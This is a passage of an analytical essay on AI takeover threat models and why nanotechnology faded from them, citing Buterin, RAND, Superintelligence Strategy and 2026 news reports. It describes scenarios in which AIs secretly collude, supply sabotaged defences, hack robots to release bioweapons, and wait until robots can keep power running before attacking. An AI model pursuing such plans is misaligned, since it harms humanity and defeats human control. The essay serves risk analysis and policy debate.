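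Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks people could use the time to build defences. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings. By his estimate, cleaner air, faster testing and stronger immune systems could together reduce the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. Even imperfect defences might deter an already powerful AI from an attack that could partly fail.

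Buterin's argument works only if the leading AI doesn't control the defences. He accepts this, and says that local authorities would have to run their own security, keep the AI out of their computers, and resist being persuaded that they had nothing to fear. The first condition isn't met in *AI 2027*, where the American and Chinese AIs are secretly on the same side and either could supply defences designed to fail. Buterin therefore opposes relying on a single well-meaning leader and wants capable AI to be spread more widely. He also wants to delay superintelligence to leave more time to prepare.

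A takeover without nanotechnology might be less complete as well as slower. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined whether an AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, disease or climate change. One of them, Michael Vermeer, writes in *Scientific American* that this would be very hard, though not quite impossible. People are scattered across the planet, and many would survive most disasters. The airborne replicators in *AGI Ruin* were meant to reach everyone.

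But an AI would not have to kill everyone to gain decisive power. If it controlled the armies, factories and power stations, the survivors might have no way to remove it. Vermeer's conclusion is therefore better evidence against extinction than against a permanent loss of control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario in which an AI hacks humanoid robots, uses them to release biological weapons, and rebuilds industry afterwards. Once nobody could resist, a doubling time of a year would hardly matter.

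This plan could fail before the rebuilding starts, because an AI that attacked while people still ran the power stations and chip factories might lose the electricity and spare parts it needed to survive. A careful AI would wait until robots could do this work, which is another reason the slow version might take years. Assemblers would remove the problem if they could supply their own power and repairs.

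### A leading force without assemblers

Drexler feared that the first state with assemblers would dominate the rest, and Hendrycks and colleagues express much the same fear about the first state with superintelligence. They distinguish two levels of advantage. At the lower level, a state could subdue its opponents without upsetting nuclear deterrence. At the higher level, which they call a "strategic monopoly", it could prevent them from retaliating with nuclear weapons and decide their fate.

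Their examples of weapons that might bring this about include cyberattacks that destroy a country's infrastructure, advanced drones, sensors that reveal every submarine, and a working missile shield. They don't list nanotechnology, though they allow for weapons that nobody has foreseen. The submarine example resembles Gubrud's swarms of sensors, except that AI provides the breakthrough.

Some writers regard superintelligence as a way to speed up all military invention, so its owner would not need to know in advance which weapon would be decisive. But without molecular assemblers, the owner would still depend on ordinary factories to build that weapon. A cyberweapon needs almost no manufacturing, while a missile shield needs a great deal. A superintelligence could therefore give its owner a sudden monopoly only if the weapon relied mostly on software or existing equipment.

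A lead that builds more slowly could still become decisive. Binder calculates that if output doubles every year, a country that starts two years early will have four times its rival's production. A difference in growth rates would have a similar effect. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay about the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, Alexander gives the example of one country growing by 150 per cent a year and the other by 100 per cent. After ten years, the first would be about nine times as large. Under the proposal, both countries would confine AI-driven growth to zones that the other could monitor.

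Drexler's warning that rulers might discard their own people also applies without assemblers. Binder thinks fully automated industry could let any government ignore its people, as a government that lives on oil revenue can.

Fear of such a lead could provoke an attack before the lead was large enough to matter, as Gubrud had expected with nanotechnology. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to turn this danger into a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to gain a monopoly would expect rivals to sabotage its AI projects by hacking them or, if necessary, bombing the data centres. This should be easier than policing assemblers, since large data centres are much harder to hide.

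*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also considers deterrence promising, but expects it to slow AI development rather than stop it permanently. If developers learned to protect their projects from hacking and other sabotage, rivals could deter them only by threatening a missile attack, which would be much more dangerous. Political leaders may not want to slow AI development anyway. Common Dreams (2026) reports that when President Trump was asked in September 2026 about slowing the industry down, he answered, "Whoever wins AI wins."

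### Why nanotechnology dropped out of the story

Two news articles from September 2026 about how AI might end humanity did not mention nanotechnology. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and AI that improves itself too fast for people to control. *How AI could put humanity at risk*, an Associated Press article published in the Los Angeles Times two weeks later, listed nuclear war, biological weapons, runaway AI and a takeover of the internet. It came closest to the subject when it described Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paper clip factories, but it did not discuss what kind of machines would do this.

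Longer forecasts still include nanotechnology, but as a later result of AI progress. According to Buterin, *AI 2027* lists nanobots as an "emerging technology" by 2030, though the AI in the story does not need them to win. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander contrasts a careful path with one that leads to "nanobots eating the solar system in 2033", and jokes about a 200-storey nano-assembly plant in somebody's backyard.

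Writers seem to have made the change partly to be more persuasive. Alexander mentions dangers he will not name because readers would call them implausible, and an *AI 2027* co-author later said it was a mistake not to give nanotechnology a much larger part in the ending. Nanotechnology's absence from the newspapers is therefore poor evidence that experts have ruled it out.

The alternatives to nanotechnology have also become much easier to believe. In 1996 Clemmensen had to imagine an AI that spread through computer networks and bought machine tools. By August 2026, Binder reports, the US government had temporarily placed export controls on an AI model because of its hacking abilities, and anyone could buy a small humanoid robot for about $13,500.
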